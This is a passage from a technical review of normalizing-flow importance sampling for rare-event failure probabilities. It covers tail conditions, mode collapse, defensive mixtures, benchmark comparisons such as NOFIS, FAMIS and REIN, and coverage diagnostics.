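Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer applies once a flow is trained on top of the mixture. A similar condition can be derived for flows. Suppose the inverse map T⁻¹ never stretches distances by more than a factor ℓ, the Jacobian determinant of T is bounded, and the base density is a standard Gaussian. Then q falls off roughly no faster than exp(−ℓ²|x|²/2), while p² falls off as exp(−|x|²). The variance is therefore finite if ℓ is below √2. For a Gaussian proposal, where T(u) = μ + σu, ℓ equals 1/σ and the condition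 is again σ² > 1/2.

Ordinary training does not enforce this condition, and the failure samples do little to help satisfy it. The exact increasing map from a standard Gaussian u to the failures above 4 has a slope of 0.18 at u = 0 and 0.69 at u = 4. The slope approaches 1 as u grows, but it exceeds the required 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 only beyond about u = 4.3. A batch of 1,000 failures corresponds to values of u up to about 3.2, so the tail of the trained flow depends on how its networks extrapolate.

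Inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian pose a more basic problem. In *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the average of exp(cx) is infinite for every c > 0. They prove that a Lipschitz map T, which never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor L, cannot turn a light-tailed distribution into a heavy-tailed one. Because |T(u)| ≤ |T(0)| + L|u|, exponential averages that are finite for u remain finite for x = T(u) if c is small enough. The result applies to affine layers, such as those of RealNVP, if their scale factors are bounded and their shifts are Lipschitz.

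RealNVP's original formula multiplies by exp(s(u₁)), which has no upper bound, so it could in principle produce heavy tails. Jaini and colleagues found that this unbounded factor made training unstable when the target had heavy tails. In practice, implementations limit s with a bounded function.

They tested such a flow on 10,000 samples from a two-dimensional Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Their tail coefficient, which measures how fast the extreme quantiles grow, was 0.15 for both the Gaussian base and the trained flow, and 0.81 for the Student-t target. These estimates are rough, since the exact values are 0 for the base and 0.5 for the target, but the flow clearly kept the tails of its base.

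Researchers have since proposed several heavy-tailed flows:

- Jaini and colleagues replace the Gaussian base with a Student-t distribution and train its degrees of freedom along with the map. In the same test, the trained flow had a tail coefficient of 0.80.
- *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) proves that if the base has equally heavy tails in every direction, a Lipschitz flow preserves that property. The paper therefore lets the tails of the base differ between directions.
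- *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) changes the transformation instead and uses maps that are not Lipschitz.
- *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) compresses heavy-tailed coordinates with a logarithm-like function, trains the flow on the compressed data, and undoes the compression after sampling. An estimate of each coordinate's tail determines which coordinates to compress.

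These methods are useful when p is heavy-tailed and the failure region extends in a heavy-tailed direction, because any light-tailed proposal then gives an estimator with infinite variance. They are less useful with Gaussian inputs, where q* has Gaussian tails too. Training the degrees of freedom on failures would probably push the base towards a Gaussian, so an analyst who wants a safety margin would have to set the degrees of freedom by hand.

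### Bridges between separated failure regions

A flow's map is continuous, so it sends connected sets to connected sets. A Gaussian base is supported on all of space, which is connected, so a flow with this base cannot produce two separated failure regions exactly. Papamakarios and colleagues point out that a flow whose base has fewer modes than its target has to put some probability in the empty space between the target's modes. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) shows this for a RealNVP flow with eight coupling layers, which left thin filaments of density between the modes.

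A flow can make the bridges thinner only by making its map steeper. In one dimension, with failure when |x| > 4, an increasing map sends the lower half of the base to the left tail and the upper half to the right tail, so it must cross the safe interval between them. If 1% of the samples land in that interval, the map's average slope there is about 320, compared with 0.19 just outside it. *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (2023) describes a theorem by Cornish and colleagues that relates the accuracy of the approximation to how strongly the map or its inverse stretches distances. *Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space* (2023) proves that the norm of the Jacobian must diverge when a flow maps a single-peaked base to disconnected regions.

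The bridge samples themselves do little harm to an estimate of a failure probability. If the rest of the proposal were perfect, a bridge containing 1% of the samples would waste only those samples.

The need for a steep map is more harmful because it can encourage mode collapse. Dropping one of the two tails adds only ln 2 to the reverse KL loss, as in the two-disc problem. With the gate steepness of 100 that Gibson and colleagues used, and with g as the distance to the nearest failure, spreading 0.4% of the samples evenly over the gap between the tails adds slightly more than ln 2. A flow that can't reach a slope of roughly 850 in the gap therefore has a lower loss if it drops one tail.

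Very steep maps also cause numerical problems. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* notes that residual flows, another architecture, can converge to such targets only by becoming non-invertible. The change-of-variables formula then no longer holds, so the importance weights computed from it are invalid.

A base with several modes, such as the mixture bases of FAMIS and of Lorek and colleagues, avoids most of this if it has enough components and they reach the right modes.

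*Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* uses learned rejection sampling. A network accepts each Gaussian draw u with probability a(u), which can leave gaps in the base distribution. The accepted draws have density b(u)a(u)/Z, where b is the Gaussian density and Z is the average acceptance rate. Z usually has no closed form, and a relative error in it shifts the failure probability estimate by the same percentage. But estimating Z requires no simulator runs, and neither do the rejected draws. With an acceptance rate of one half, a million draws are enough to estimate Z to within about 0.1%.

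*Piecewise Normalizing Flows* (2023) sorts the target samples into clusters before training and fits a separate flow to each cluster. For importance sampling, this requires failure samples from every mode in advance. Each flow has a Gaussian base and a density that is positive everywhere, so computing a weight takes one inverse pass through every flow, while FAMIS needs only a single pass.

Papamakarios and colleagues also describe flows that add artificial coordinates so that the map can go around obstacles. The density of x alone is then an integral over the added coordinates, so the weights have to use the joint density of x and those coordinates.

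### Mixing in the input density

The most general protection against thin tails is a defensive mixture that includes p itself. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing a share λ of the samples from the original distribution:

q_λ(x) = λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x).

Since q_λ(x) ≥ λp(x), no importance weight can exceed 1/λ. This also limits the variance:

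Var(P̂) ≤ (1/N) (P_f/λ − P_f²).

For a rare event, this bound is almost exactly 1/λ times the variance of plain Monte Carlo. It holds for any input density, any failure region and any q, including a flow with unchecked tails. It applies only if the final estimate uses the mixture, which the final estimate in FAMIS does not.

The defensive share takes samples away from the trained proposal. If q were equal to q*, a share of λ = 0.1 would raise the number of runs needed for 10% precision from one to about 11. Hesterberg usually chooses λ between 0.1 and 0.5 and reports that results are not very sensitive to the choice as long as λ is not close to zero. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out that the upper bound is smallest at λ = 1, which is plain Monte Carlo, so minimising the bound is not a useful way to choose λ.

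*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) notes that the variance can still be much larger than that of the best component alone. The paper reduces this loss with control variates, which are correction terms with known averages. With the best correction, the estimate is nearly as good as one that uses only the samples from the best component. If λ = 0.1 and q is good, this would mean losing about a tenth of the samples.

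The input density is not always the best defensive component. The table compares proposals for failure at x ≥ 4, including the narrow Gaussian that minimizes the forward KL.

| Proposal | Runs for 10% precision |
|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 3.2 million |
| Gaussian at 4.23 with σ² = 1 | 450 |
| Gaussian at 4.23 with σ² = 0.0467 | no number suffices |
| The narrow Gaussian with 10% from p | about 15,000 |
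| The narrow Gaussian with 10% from the Gaussian with σ² = 1 | about 70 |

Adding p makes the variance finite, but p puts very few samples between 5.4 and 6, where the weights remain large. A wide Gaussian centred on the failures covers that range much better. The proof of the mixture theorem needs only one wide component, so with Gaussian inputs, an analyst can guarantee finite variance by mixing a trained flow with a small share of a sufficiently wide Gaussian.

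In *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026) study how large the defensive share λ should be when the proposal is learned from samples. Their variance bound has one term proportional to the learned density's error divided by λ and another proportional to λ/(1 − λ), so a small share is risky when the learned density is poor, and a large share is wasteful when it is good. If the error falls as N^(−η) with N training samples, they recommend a share that falls as N^(−η/2).

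This bound requires a defensive density with fairly heavy tails, such as a Cauchy density. If the defensive density is p and the target is q*, the bound is infinite on an unbounded failure region, although the simpler 1/λ argument still holds. With a Cauchy component, the limit on the weights is of little practical use in high dimensions, because the maximum ratio of a standard Gaussian density to a standard Cauchy density grows from 1.52 in one dimension to about 10¹⁸ with 100 independent coordinates.

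Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues also prove a negative result for proposals without a defensive part. For a standard kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian on each training sample, they construct a target for every sample size n on which the average error is at least a fixed constant. Because the target changes with n, this worst-case result does not rule out convergence on a given problem.

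None of these bounds helps much with a missed failure mode. In the earlier example, the system fails above 4.5 or below −4, and the proposal covers only the right tail. With λ = 0.1, each sample has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ of landing in the left tail, which accounts for 90% of P_f. In 97% of runs with 10,000 samples, no sample lands there, and the estimate is about a tenth of P_f, with an observed coefficient of variation of about 0.3%. If one sample does land there, it has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 29 times P_f.

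The variance stays below its cap, but 10% precision takes about 26 million runs, compared with 2.9 million for plain Monte Carlo. Only a tenth of the samples are defensive, and each of those is no more likely to land in the left tail than a plain Monte Carlo sample. Getting a 95% chance of at least one failure on the left therefore takes about 950,000 runs, ten times as many as with plain Monte Carlo.

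## Benchmarks where the failure probability is known

A proposal that misses a failure mode gives an estimate that is too low, even if its samples look consistent. Comparing the estimate with a known failure probability reveals the error. Only a few of the problems below have an exact answer. For most, the reference value comes from plain Monte Carlo with a very large number of samples, in some cases 10¹⁰.

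The papers measure error on different scales. The NOFIS tests use base-10 logarithms, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two has a log error of 0.30. Helal and Elvira use natural logarithms, as do Lorek and colleagues, which gives the same estimate a log error of 0.69.

### NOFIS on ten problems

*Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (2023) compares NOFIS with six other methods on five mathematical functions and five engineering models, all with independent standard Gaussian inputs. Each error is averaged over 20 repeats, except in the ResNet case, which has four. The simulator run counts include the runs used for training.

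| Problem | Inputs | P_f | NOFIS runs | NOFIS log error | Subset simulation runs | Subset simulation log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs | 2 | 4.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 32,000 | 0.11 | 42,000 | 0.23 |
| Cube | 6 | 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ | 197,500 | 0.078 | 206,000 | 0.096 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 4.69 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,000 | 0.32 | 7,000 | 0.40 |
| Levy | 20 | 3.70 × 10⁻⁶ | 48,200 | 0.44 | 49,000 | 0.53 |
| Powell | 40 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 7,000 | 0.38 | 9,000 | 5.80 |
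| Amplifier | 5 | 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ | 45,000 | 0.07 | 45,000 | 0.08 |
| Oscillator | 6 | 1.81 × 10⁻⁶ | 31,000 | 0.12 | 45,000 | 0.13 |
| Charge pump | 16 | 5.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 35,000 | 0.12 | 45,000 | 0.15 |
| Photonic splitter | 26 | 4.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,500 | 0.11 | 35,000 | 0.18 |
| ResNet | 62 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 18,000 | 0.61 | 20,000 | 0.55 |

The amplifier fails when its gain is 71.8 dB or less, and the charge pump fails when the mismatch in its output current reaches 370 µA. The oscillator models a toy car and fails when the car moves at least 2.6 m. The splitter fails when it transmits no more than 31.7% of the light. In the ResNet case, the inputs perturb the parameters of an image-recognition network, which fails when its performance on test images drops far enough.

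NOFIS has the lower error in nine of the ten cases, but most of the differences are small. If the log errors are roughly normal, an average error over 20 repeats has a standard error of about 17% of its value. By that measure, NOFIS beats subset simulation clearly on the two discs and narrowly on the splitter. On the amplifier, the oscillator, the charge pump and three of the mathematical functions, the difference could easily be due to chance. NOFIS did use about 30% fewer runs on the oscillator and 20% fewer on the charge pump. In the ResNet case, four repeats are too few to tell which method is more accurate, and both were typically off by a factor of about four.

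The only very large gap was on the Powell function, 0.38 against 5.80. The 5.80, equivalent to a factor of 630,000, is an average that probably includes some estimates of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the paper replaces an estimate of zero with 10⁻²⁰, which gives an error of 15.5 on this problem. The average would fit seven repeats that returned zero and thirteen that were off by a factor of about four.

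Subset simulation normally sets each level so that a fixed share of its current samples reaches it, which prevents it from estimating a probability of zero. In these tests, it had to use the levels chosen for NOFIS. The next-best method on the Powell function, with an error of 0.84, was scaled-sigma sampling, which widens the input distribution and extrapolates back to the original.

The Powell problem doesn't test for missed failure modes either. Its function is zero at the origin, which is the most likely input, and rises in every direction. Failure is defined as a small value, so the only failure region is a small one around the origin, and the flow has to contract towards it.

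The same treatment of zeros affects plain Monte Carlo. On the Rosenbrock function, its average error was 1.87, compared with 0.32 for NOFIS at the same 7,000 runs. A zero estimate counts as an error of 16.7 there, so two of the twenty repeats must have had no failures, and the other eighteen must have had an average error of about 0.23, lower than that of NOFIS. In the ResNet case, the same arithmetic gives one repeat without a failure and three with an average error of about 0.29, half that of NOFIS. A repeat without a failure is still somewhat informative, since 20,000 safe runs put P_f below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence.

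The two-disc problem is the only one in the table that clearly has separate failure modes. A repeat that lost one disc would have an error of 0.30, so with an average error of 0.11, up to seven of the 20 repeats could have lost one. The plots of trained flows show both discs, but we can't tell from the table alone how often NOFIS loses one.

Lorek and colleagues later applied a Gaussian mixture, trained by reverse KL, to the ResNet problem. They report an average estimate of 5.69 × 10⁻⁵ and a coefficient of variation of 0.9% from 100,000 final samples. At that rate, about 790 final samples would give a coefficient of variation of 10%. This count excludes their training runs, so the comparison with NOFIS is not exact, but the case that NOFIS handled worst does not seem to need a flow.

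### Two components for four failure regions

Helal and Elvira test FAMIS on five two-dimensional failure regions, most of them adapted from the NOFIS experiments. They repeat each test 100 times and report the root-mean-square error divided by P_f. A batch size of K requires 700 × K + 2,000 simulator runs, which is 37,000 for their smallest batch size (K = 50) and 702,000 for their largest (K = 1,000). The table also lists the error that plain Monte Carlo would have with the same number of runs.

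| Region | P_f | Runs | FAMIS, 2 components | FAMIS, 4 components | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs | 4.79 × 10⁻⁶ | 37,000 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 2.4 |
| | | 702,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Ring | 2.15 × 10⁻³ | 37,000 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.11 |
| | | 702,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| Four corners | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,000 | 0.510 | 0.033 | 1.6 |
| | | 702,000 | 0.381 | 0.014 | 0.36 |
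| Four petals | 2.96 × 10⁻³ | 37,000 | 0.142 | 0.124 | 0.095 |
| | | 702,000 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Four branches | 2.91 × 10⁻² | 37,000 | 0.083 | 0.182 | 0.030 |
| | | 702,000 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.007 |

In the "four corners" problem, the system fails when |x₁x₂| ≥ 10, which gives one failure region in each quadrant, all equally likely. With two components, the error is 0.51 at the smallest batch size. A proposal that covers only two of the four regions estimates half of P_f, an error of 0.50. Increasing the batch size twentyfold only reduces the error to 0.38, slightly worse than plain Monte Carlo. An error of 0.38 would result if 58% of repeats missed two regions and the rest were accurate. With four components, the error is between 0.014 and 0.033.

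An engineer who does not know the number of failure regions would have no reference value to check an estimate against. If FAMIS with two components found two regions each time, repeated estimates would agree closely on half the true probability. Training again with four components would reveal the error but require another 37,000 runs at the smallest batch size. Agreement between the estimates with four and eight components would be reassuring, but both could still miss the same region.

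Starting with many components as a precaution can increase the error. On the four-branch region with the smallest batches, going from two components to four raised the error from 0.083 to 0.182. Helal and Elvira explain that extra components help there only when the batches are large enough to update them all reliably.

The lesson about the number of components comes mostly from the four-corner example. The ring, the petals and the branches are each a single connected region. The formula for the petals describes a ring thicker along the diagonals, and the four branches join further out. Two components can cover these shapes because the shared flow bends the components.

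Plain Monte Carlo would also be more accurate than the method on petals and branches at the same number of runs, in all but one of the cases shown. Failures are too common in these benchmarks for training a learned proposal to be worthwhile. The method does far better on the two discs, where failure is rare. Its error of 0.017 there shows that it missed neither disc in any of the 100 repeats, because missing one even once would have raised the error to at least 0.05.

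The errors reported for the two discs at large batch sizes look too small for the stated settings. The sigmoid gate has a maximum steepness of 25, so even a flow that matched the gated target perfectly would draw about 8% of its samples from the safe region. With the 2,000 samples used for the final estimate, this would give an error of about 0.007. Helal and Elvira report 0.004 to 0.006 for K = 500 and 0.002 for K = 1,000. They may have used a steeper gate or more final samples in this example.

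### REIN, high dimensions and the funnel

REIN's own benchmarks cover very small failure probabilities, several failure modes and many inputs. In the 2023 conference paper, Dasgupta and Johnson compared REIN with subset simulation and the cross-entropy method. *REIN*, the journal paper, concludes that the method is useful for high-dimensional problems with very small failure probabilities.

Helal and Elvira later ran REIN on a problem with 100 to 300 standard Gaussian inputs. The system fails when the sum of the inputs, divided by the square root of their number, exceeds 4 plus three penalty terms. The penalties are a square, a fourth power and an eighth power of combinations of the first nine inputs, which confine failures to a narrow range in a few directions. FAMIS used two components and 72,000 runs. The errors below are absolute natural-log errors averaged over 100 repeats, so 0.12 corresponds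 to about 12%.

| Inputs | P_f | FAMIS | REIN | Subset simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.197 |
| 200 | 3.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.101 | 0.158 | 0.201 |
| 300 | 3.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.120 | 0.134 | 0.208 |

FAMIS was clearly more accurate than REIN with 100 and 200 inputs, but with 300 the difference is about the size of its standard error. FAMIS's error doubled between 100 and 300 inputs, while REIN's hardly changed, so the ranking might not hold with more inputs. Both flow methods beat subset simulation, even though subset simulation used 50,000 samples per level, probably about 320,000 runs in total.

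The second comparison uses Neal's funnel as the input distribution. The last input, x_D, is standard normal, and each of the others is normal with variance exp(x_D), so the others spread widely when x_D is large and very little when it is small. The system fails inside a sphere centred at −6 on the x_D axis, towards the narrow end of the funnel.

| Inputs | P_f | FAMIS | REIN | Subset simulation |
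|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.089 |
| 31 | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.042 | 1.362 | 0.120 |
| 51 | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.075 | 6.054 | 0.131 |
| 101 | 6.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.048 | no result | 0.220 |

REIN was nearly as accurate as FAMIS with two inputs but became much less accurate as the number of inputs grew. At 51 inputs, its log error was 6.05, which means its estimates were typically off by a factor of more than 400. REIN also used more runs than FAMIS, 305,000 compared with 72,000.

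REIN's coefficients of variation at 31 and 51 inputs appear as 1.90 and 3.32 in a column of percentages, but they seem to be ratios, meaning 190% and 332%. If the estimates at 31 inputs varied by only 1.90% around their mean of 1.52 × 10⁻⁵, the log error would be about 0.21, not 1.36. If the figures are ratios, REIN's estimates were widely scattered, and an engineer who repeated the analysis would have noticed. REIN's results therefore do not support Helal and Elvira's suggestion that some methods had a small coefficient of variation and a large error because they consistently explored the wrong part of the funnel.

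ASTPA, which samples an approximate target with Markov chains and then corrects the result, needed fewer runs than FAMIS on the funnel. Its log errors, which Helal and Elvira took from the original publication, ranged from 0.072 to 0.134. ASTPA is probably the better choice for a simulator too slow to run even 72,000 times.

Both problems have a single failure region. They test whether a flow can follow a difficult shape in many dimensions, but not whether it can find several failure regions in that many dimensions.

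### The coverage-first pipeline

Lorek and colleagues test their pipeline on seven main problems and use 100,000 samples for each final estimate. Three of the problems (the two discs, Powell and ResNet) come from the NOFIS tests. In the 100-input linear problem, the failure region has a flat boundary, and the exact failure probability is 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. In the lognormal problem, failure means that the sum of ten correlated lognormal variables exceeds 40,000. The other two problems are two-dimensional tests from structural reliability.

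A repeat counts as failed if its estimate is zero or not finite. The unconstrained search, which has no lower limit on the covariances, failed in 99 of 100 repeats across five of the problems. With the limit, neither the search nor any later stage failed in any repeat. This is strong evidence that unweighted fitting needs some protection against collapse.

However, the count does not detect wrong answers. The unconstrained search has no failures on the Powell function, yet its average estimate is one sixtieth of the reference value. It also has no failures on the lognormal problem, although the detailed table lists its estimate as zero.

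The constrained cross-entropy mixture with 16 components is an even clearer case on the linear problem. None of its 20 repeats failed by this count, and the mixture satisfies the theorem that guarantees finite variance. But the estimates ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. Their average was 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, only a sixth of P_f, and almost all of that came from the largest estimate. The other 19 averaged about 10⁻⁷.

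The table still lists this mixture's variance as 380 million times smaller than that of plain Monte Carlo, the largest reduction reported for any method. It lists the coefficient of variation as 64%, although the spread between the 20 estimates is about 450%. The listed variance and coefficient of variation must therefore both come from the samples within each repeat. As the theory predicts, these statistics look best when the samples miss the regions that contribute most to the failure probability. Only the comparison with the exact answer revealed the error, with an average log error of 8.2.

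### How much the flow adds

The main summary table in this paper wrongly names plain Monte Carlo as the best baseline on all three two-dimensional problems. It lists a coefficient of variation of 0.39% on the two discs, but the correct figure for 100,000 samples is 144%. This looks like a copying error, because the Monte Carlo entries in the detailed tables repeat those of the forward-KL version of the pipeline with a flow. Correcting it favours the pipeline, since the strongest remaining baseline in the summary is less accurate.

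The next table gives the number of final samples needed for 10% precision. The plain Monte Carlo numbers come from the exact formula, and the others are converted from coefficients of variation. "One-stage mixture" is the best Gaussian mixture trained by forward or reverse KL without the separate search, with or without the covariance limit. None of the numbers includes samples used for training.

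| Problem | Inputs | Plain Monte Carlo | One-stage mixture | Pipeline without flow | Pipeline with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs | 2 | 20.9 million | 310 | 520 | 150 |
| Piecewise boundary | 2 | 45,000 | 170 | 240 | 35 |
| Tilted boundary | 2 | 24,000 | 46 | 190 | 110 |
| Lognormal sum | 10 | 210,000 | 360 | 460 | 390 |
| Powell | 40 | 3.2 million | 750 | 18,500 | 8,900 |
| ResNet | 62 | 1.7 million | 750 | 460 | 390 |
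| Linear | 100 | 430,000 | 71 | 370 | 290 |

Adding a flow to the constrained mixture reduces the number of final samples by a factor of 1.2 to 7. The gain is largest in two dimensions and only about 20% to 30% on the ResNet, lognormal and linear problems. The flow took about 40 seconds to train on the ResNet problem. Lorek and colleagues describe such gains as useful but moderate.

In one dimension, the flow barely reduces the coefficient of variation. The input is standard normal, and failure occurs when |x| > 4. The constrained mixture has a coefficient of variation of 0.54% after the forward-KL refit, and the flow reduces it to 0.53%.

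The pipeline with a flow beats the best one-stage mixture on three of the seven problems. The summary table leaves out the unconstrained one-stage mixtures because they are unreliable. The unconstrained cross-entropy mixture is the best method on the Powell function but gave an estimate of zero on the linear and ResNet problems. An analyst would not know in advance whether it would work on a given problem.

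The same uncertainty affects the choice between the two versions of the pipeline. On the linear problem, the reverse-KL version with a flow needs about 290 final samples for 10% precision, while the forward-KL version needs about 320,000, not much better than plain Monte Carlo. Here a user can detect the problem from the samples alone, since the forward-KL version still has a coefficient of variation of 18% with 100,000 samples.

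### The defensive mixture and gradient restarts

Lorek and colleagues also compare their covariance limit with a defensive mixture, which draws a share λ of its samples from the input density p. They test this on the two discs, training the rest of the mixture by reverse KL. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the defensive mixture's coefficient of variation was between 7.5% and 9.8%. The coefficient was 1.8% for the reverse-KL mixture with the covariance limit, 0.7% for the pipeline with a reverse-KL refit, and 0.4% for the same pipeline with a flow.

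This comparison is a poor test of defensive sampling. The discs are bounded, so the defensive part has no thin tail to correct. Its samples also almost never fail, because an input drawn from p lands in a disc about once in 200,000 draws. The unconstrained mixture already had a coefficient of variation of 7.0% without a defensive part, so adding one did little except replace some useful samples. A fairer test would use an unbounded failure region and a proposal with thin tails.

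Lorek and colleagues tried replacing the search stage with gradient restarts, but these could miss failure modes even in simple settings. One reason is that few starting points may lead to a given mode. If only 5% do, ten restarts miss the mode about 60% of the time, however much of P_f it contains.

### Baselines, tuning and symmetric failure modes

Except for the ASTPA figures, the researchers who proposed a method also ran its competitors in the comparisons above, and the competitors' results vary a great deal between papers. In the NOFIS tests, the cross-entropy method with a Gaussian mixture used 7,900 runs in total and had an error of 15.6 on the Powell function, so practically every repeat must have returned zero. Lorek and colleagues estimated the same probability using an unconstrained cross-entropy mixture, with a coefficient of variation of 0.9%, from 100,000 final samples and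 further runs for training. The differences in budget and implementation matter more here than the name of the method.

Subset simulation also did suspiciously badly in the tests by Lorek and colleagues. On the linear problem, its coefficient of variation was 39%, compared with 21% for plain Monte Carlo, when both used about 100,000 runs. Four levels of 25,000 independent samples would give about 3.5%. Correlation within the Markov chains raises this figure, but it would have to increase the variance more than a hundredfold to explain the result, so a poor choice of settings seems more likely.

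The log errors in the same tables are not comparable across methods. For subset simulation, they match the log error of the average estimate, so high and low estimates cancel before the error is calculated. For the pipeline, they are averages of the individual log errors, which are larger. This difference favours subset simulation, so it does not explain the poor coefficient of variation.

Researchers also tuned the methods on problems with known answers. In a NOFIS test of the gate steepness τ, the best value reduced the error from 0.07 to 0.026 on the amplifier, from 0.12 to 0.054 on the charge pump and from 0.11 to 0.023 on the splitter. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* presents this as evidence that careful tuning could improve the method further, but finding the best τ this way requires knowing P_f. Helal and Elvira say that they carefully tuned every method for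 each example. Tuning every method is fair to the competitors, but it makes the results look better than those an engineer would get on a new problem.

The papers also differ in what they count, which adds to the uncertainty. The NOFIS and FAMIS totals include training, while the 100,000 samples of Lorek and colleagues cover only the final estimate. The NOFIS totals leave out any extra runs needed for the derivatives of g.

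The repeats do not always measure the same thing either. Lorek and colleagues describe two of their tests in enough detail to show that all 20 repeats drew new samples from one trained proposal. If training lost a failure mode one time in three, either all 20 repeats in such a test would have the resulting error or none would. Their results with 6 and 16 components are also identical to every printed digit for the coverage-first methods on six of the seven problems. Separate experiments would be unlikely to match this closely, so the tables are little help in choosing how many components to use.

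Two of the reference values may be inaccurate. On the Powell function, several quite different mixtures agree on 3.39 × 10⁻⁵ with a spread of 1% to 3%, but the reference value is 3.15 × 10⁻⁵. On the ResNet problem, the best estimates cluster around 5.68 × 10⁻⁵, but the reference value is 6.00 × 10⁻⁵. Either the references are several percent off or the problem definitions differ slightly. These discrepancies are too small to explain errors by a factor of two, but they make log errors below about 0.07 meaningless on these two problems.

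A more serious gap is that none of these benchmarks has unequal failure modes. The two discs, the two tails of |x| > 4 and the four corners are all symmetric, so within each benchmark every mode contains the same share of P_f and lies at the same distance from the origin. An early batch is then about equally likely to reach any of them. In the earlier example with failure above 4.5 or below −4, a proposal that covers only the tail above 4.5 misses 90% of P_f. That example has an exact answer, needs no simulator, and could be extended to many dimensions by adding inputs that do not affect g.

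Helal and Elvira come closest to such a test with a density that has three peaks containing 55%, 30% and 15% of the probability. FAMIS covered all three peaks, but the evidence is a plot of the trained proposal, and the example involves no rare event.

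## Experiments on mode collapse and the checks that detect it

The benchmarks above report only the final error, so it is hard to tell whether a flow lost a failure mode or erred for another reason. Physicists and chemists have tested for lost modes more directly by training flows on densities whose modes they already know. These densities have the form e^(−S(x))/Z, where the action S is a known function and Z is an unknown constant. Estimating Z is the same problem as estimating P_f, with e^(−S(x)) in place of I(x)p(x).

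The search problem differs more. S is smooth, it and its gradient are quick to compute, and the modes are often mirror images. A simulator is slower, its failure modes usually differ in size, and nobody knows beforehand how many there are.

### A lattice field with two mirror-image modes

Nicoli and colleagues trained flows on a model from lattice field theory, which assigns a real number xᵢ to each site of a grid. Their grids had 16 × 8 and 64 × 8 sites, so the flows had 128 and 512 dimensions. The action is

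S(x) = Σᵢ [−2κ xᵢ(xᵢ′ + xᵢ″) + (1 − 2λ)xᵢ² + λxᵢ⁴],

where xᵢ′ and xᵢ″ are the values at the next site in each of the two grid directions, and λ = 0.022. The first term makes neighbours likely to have the same sign, and κ sets its strength. Changing the sign of every value leaves S the same. Above κ of about 0.275, the target therefore has two equally likely modes, one with a positive average value and one with a negative average, and the region between them becomes less likely as κ grows.

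At κ = 0.5, Nicoli and colleagues compared three flows. Two used the reverse KL, one of them with the sign symmetry built into its architecture. The third used the forward KL and learned from 50 million samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses the gradient of S to make long moves. On the smaller grid, the reverse-KL flow without the symmetry missed the negative mode, while the symmetric flow covered both modes. On the larger grid, both reverse-KL flows missed most of the target. The forward-KL flow matched the Markov chain samples closely on both grids.

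The experiments estimated the free energy, −T log Z, where T is the temperature and Z is the partition function. Flows that missed part of the target distribution underestimated Z and therefore overestimated the free energy. The error bars, which came from the spread of the samples, were often too small to see on the plots.

To detect the loss, Nicoli and colleagues estimate Z in two ways. The usual estimate averages e^(−S(x))/q(x) over the flow's samples. The other averages q(x)/e^(−S(x)) over samples from the target, which estimates 1/Z. If the flow misses part of the target, the first estimate is typically too low. If the flow has spurious modes that contain no target samples, the second estimate of Z is typically too high. At least in typical runs, the two estimates therefore bracket the true value.

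The ratio of the first estimate to the second measures coverage on a scale from 0 to 1. For the flow that dropped a mode on the smaller grid, the ratio was about 0.5 for κ between 0.4 and 0.7. On the larger grid, it fell towards 0 for the reverse-KL flows and stayed close to 1 for the forward-KL flow.

This measure works only if the target samples cover every mode. If the Markov chain had stayed in one mode, a flow trained on its samples would have learned only that mode. Both estimates would then equal half of Z, and the coverage would be 1. Occasionally flipping the sign of the whole configuration prevented this, but doing so requires knowing the symmetry.

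Forward-KL training on Markov chain samples is also their main remedy. Training a flow is useful even when target samples are already available, because the samples alone do not give Z. The conventional method finds Z by running many chains along a path of parameter values and adding up the differences, whereas a flow needs only one chain. Similarly, a set of failures drawn from q* does not give P_f. However, subset simulation already estimates P_f while generating failures, so a flow fitted to them would mainly improve the precision of that estimate.

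### Forward and reverse effective sample size

The effective sample size is also easier to interpret with target samples. Let ρ(x) = q*(x)/q(x), where q* now stands for any target. As a share of the number of samples, the effective sample size is

1/E_q[ρ(x)²] = 1/E_q*[ρ(x)].

The two expressions are equal because q ρ² = q* ρ. The reverse version estimates the left side using samples from the flow, and the forward version estimates the right side using samples from the target.

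Suppose the target has two equally probable modes, and the flow fits the first well but has a millionth of the correct density in the second. As in the earlier two-tail example, the reverse effective sample size is close to 1 in most runs. The forward effective sample size is about 0.000002, because half of the target samples land in the second mode, where ρ is a million. Detecting this takes few target samples. The chance that ten independent samples all miss the second mode is about one in a thousand. For a mode with 10% of the probability, 29 samples give a 95% chance of at least one hit.

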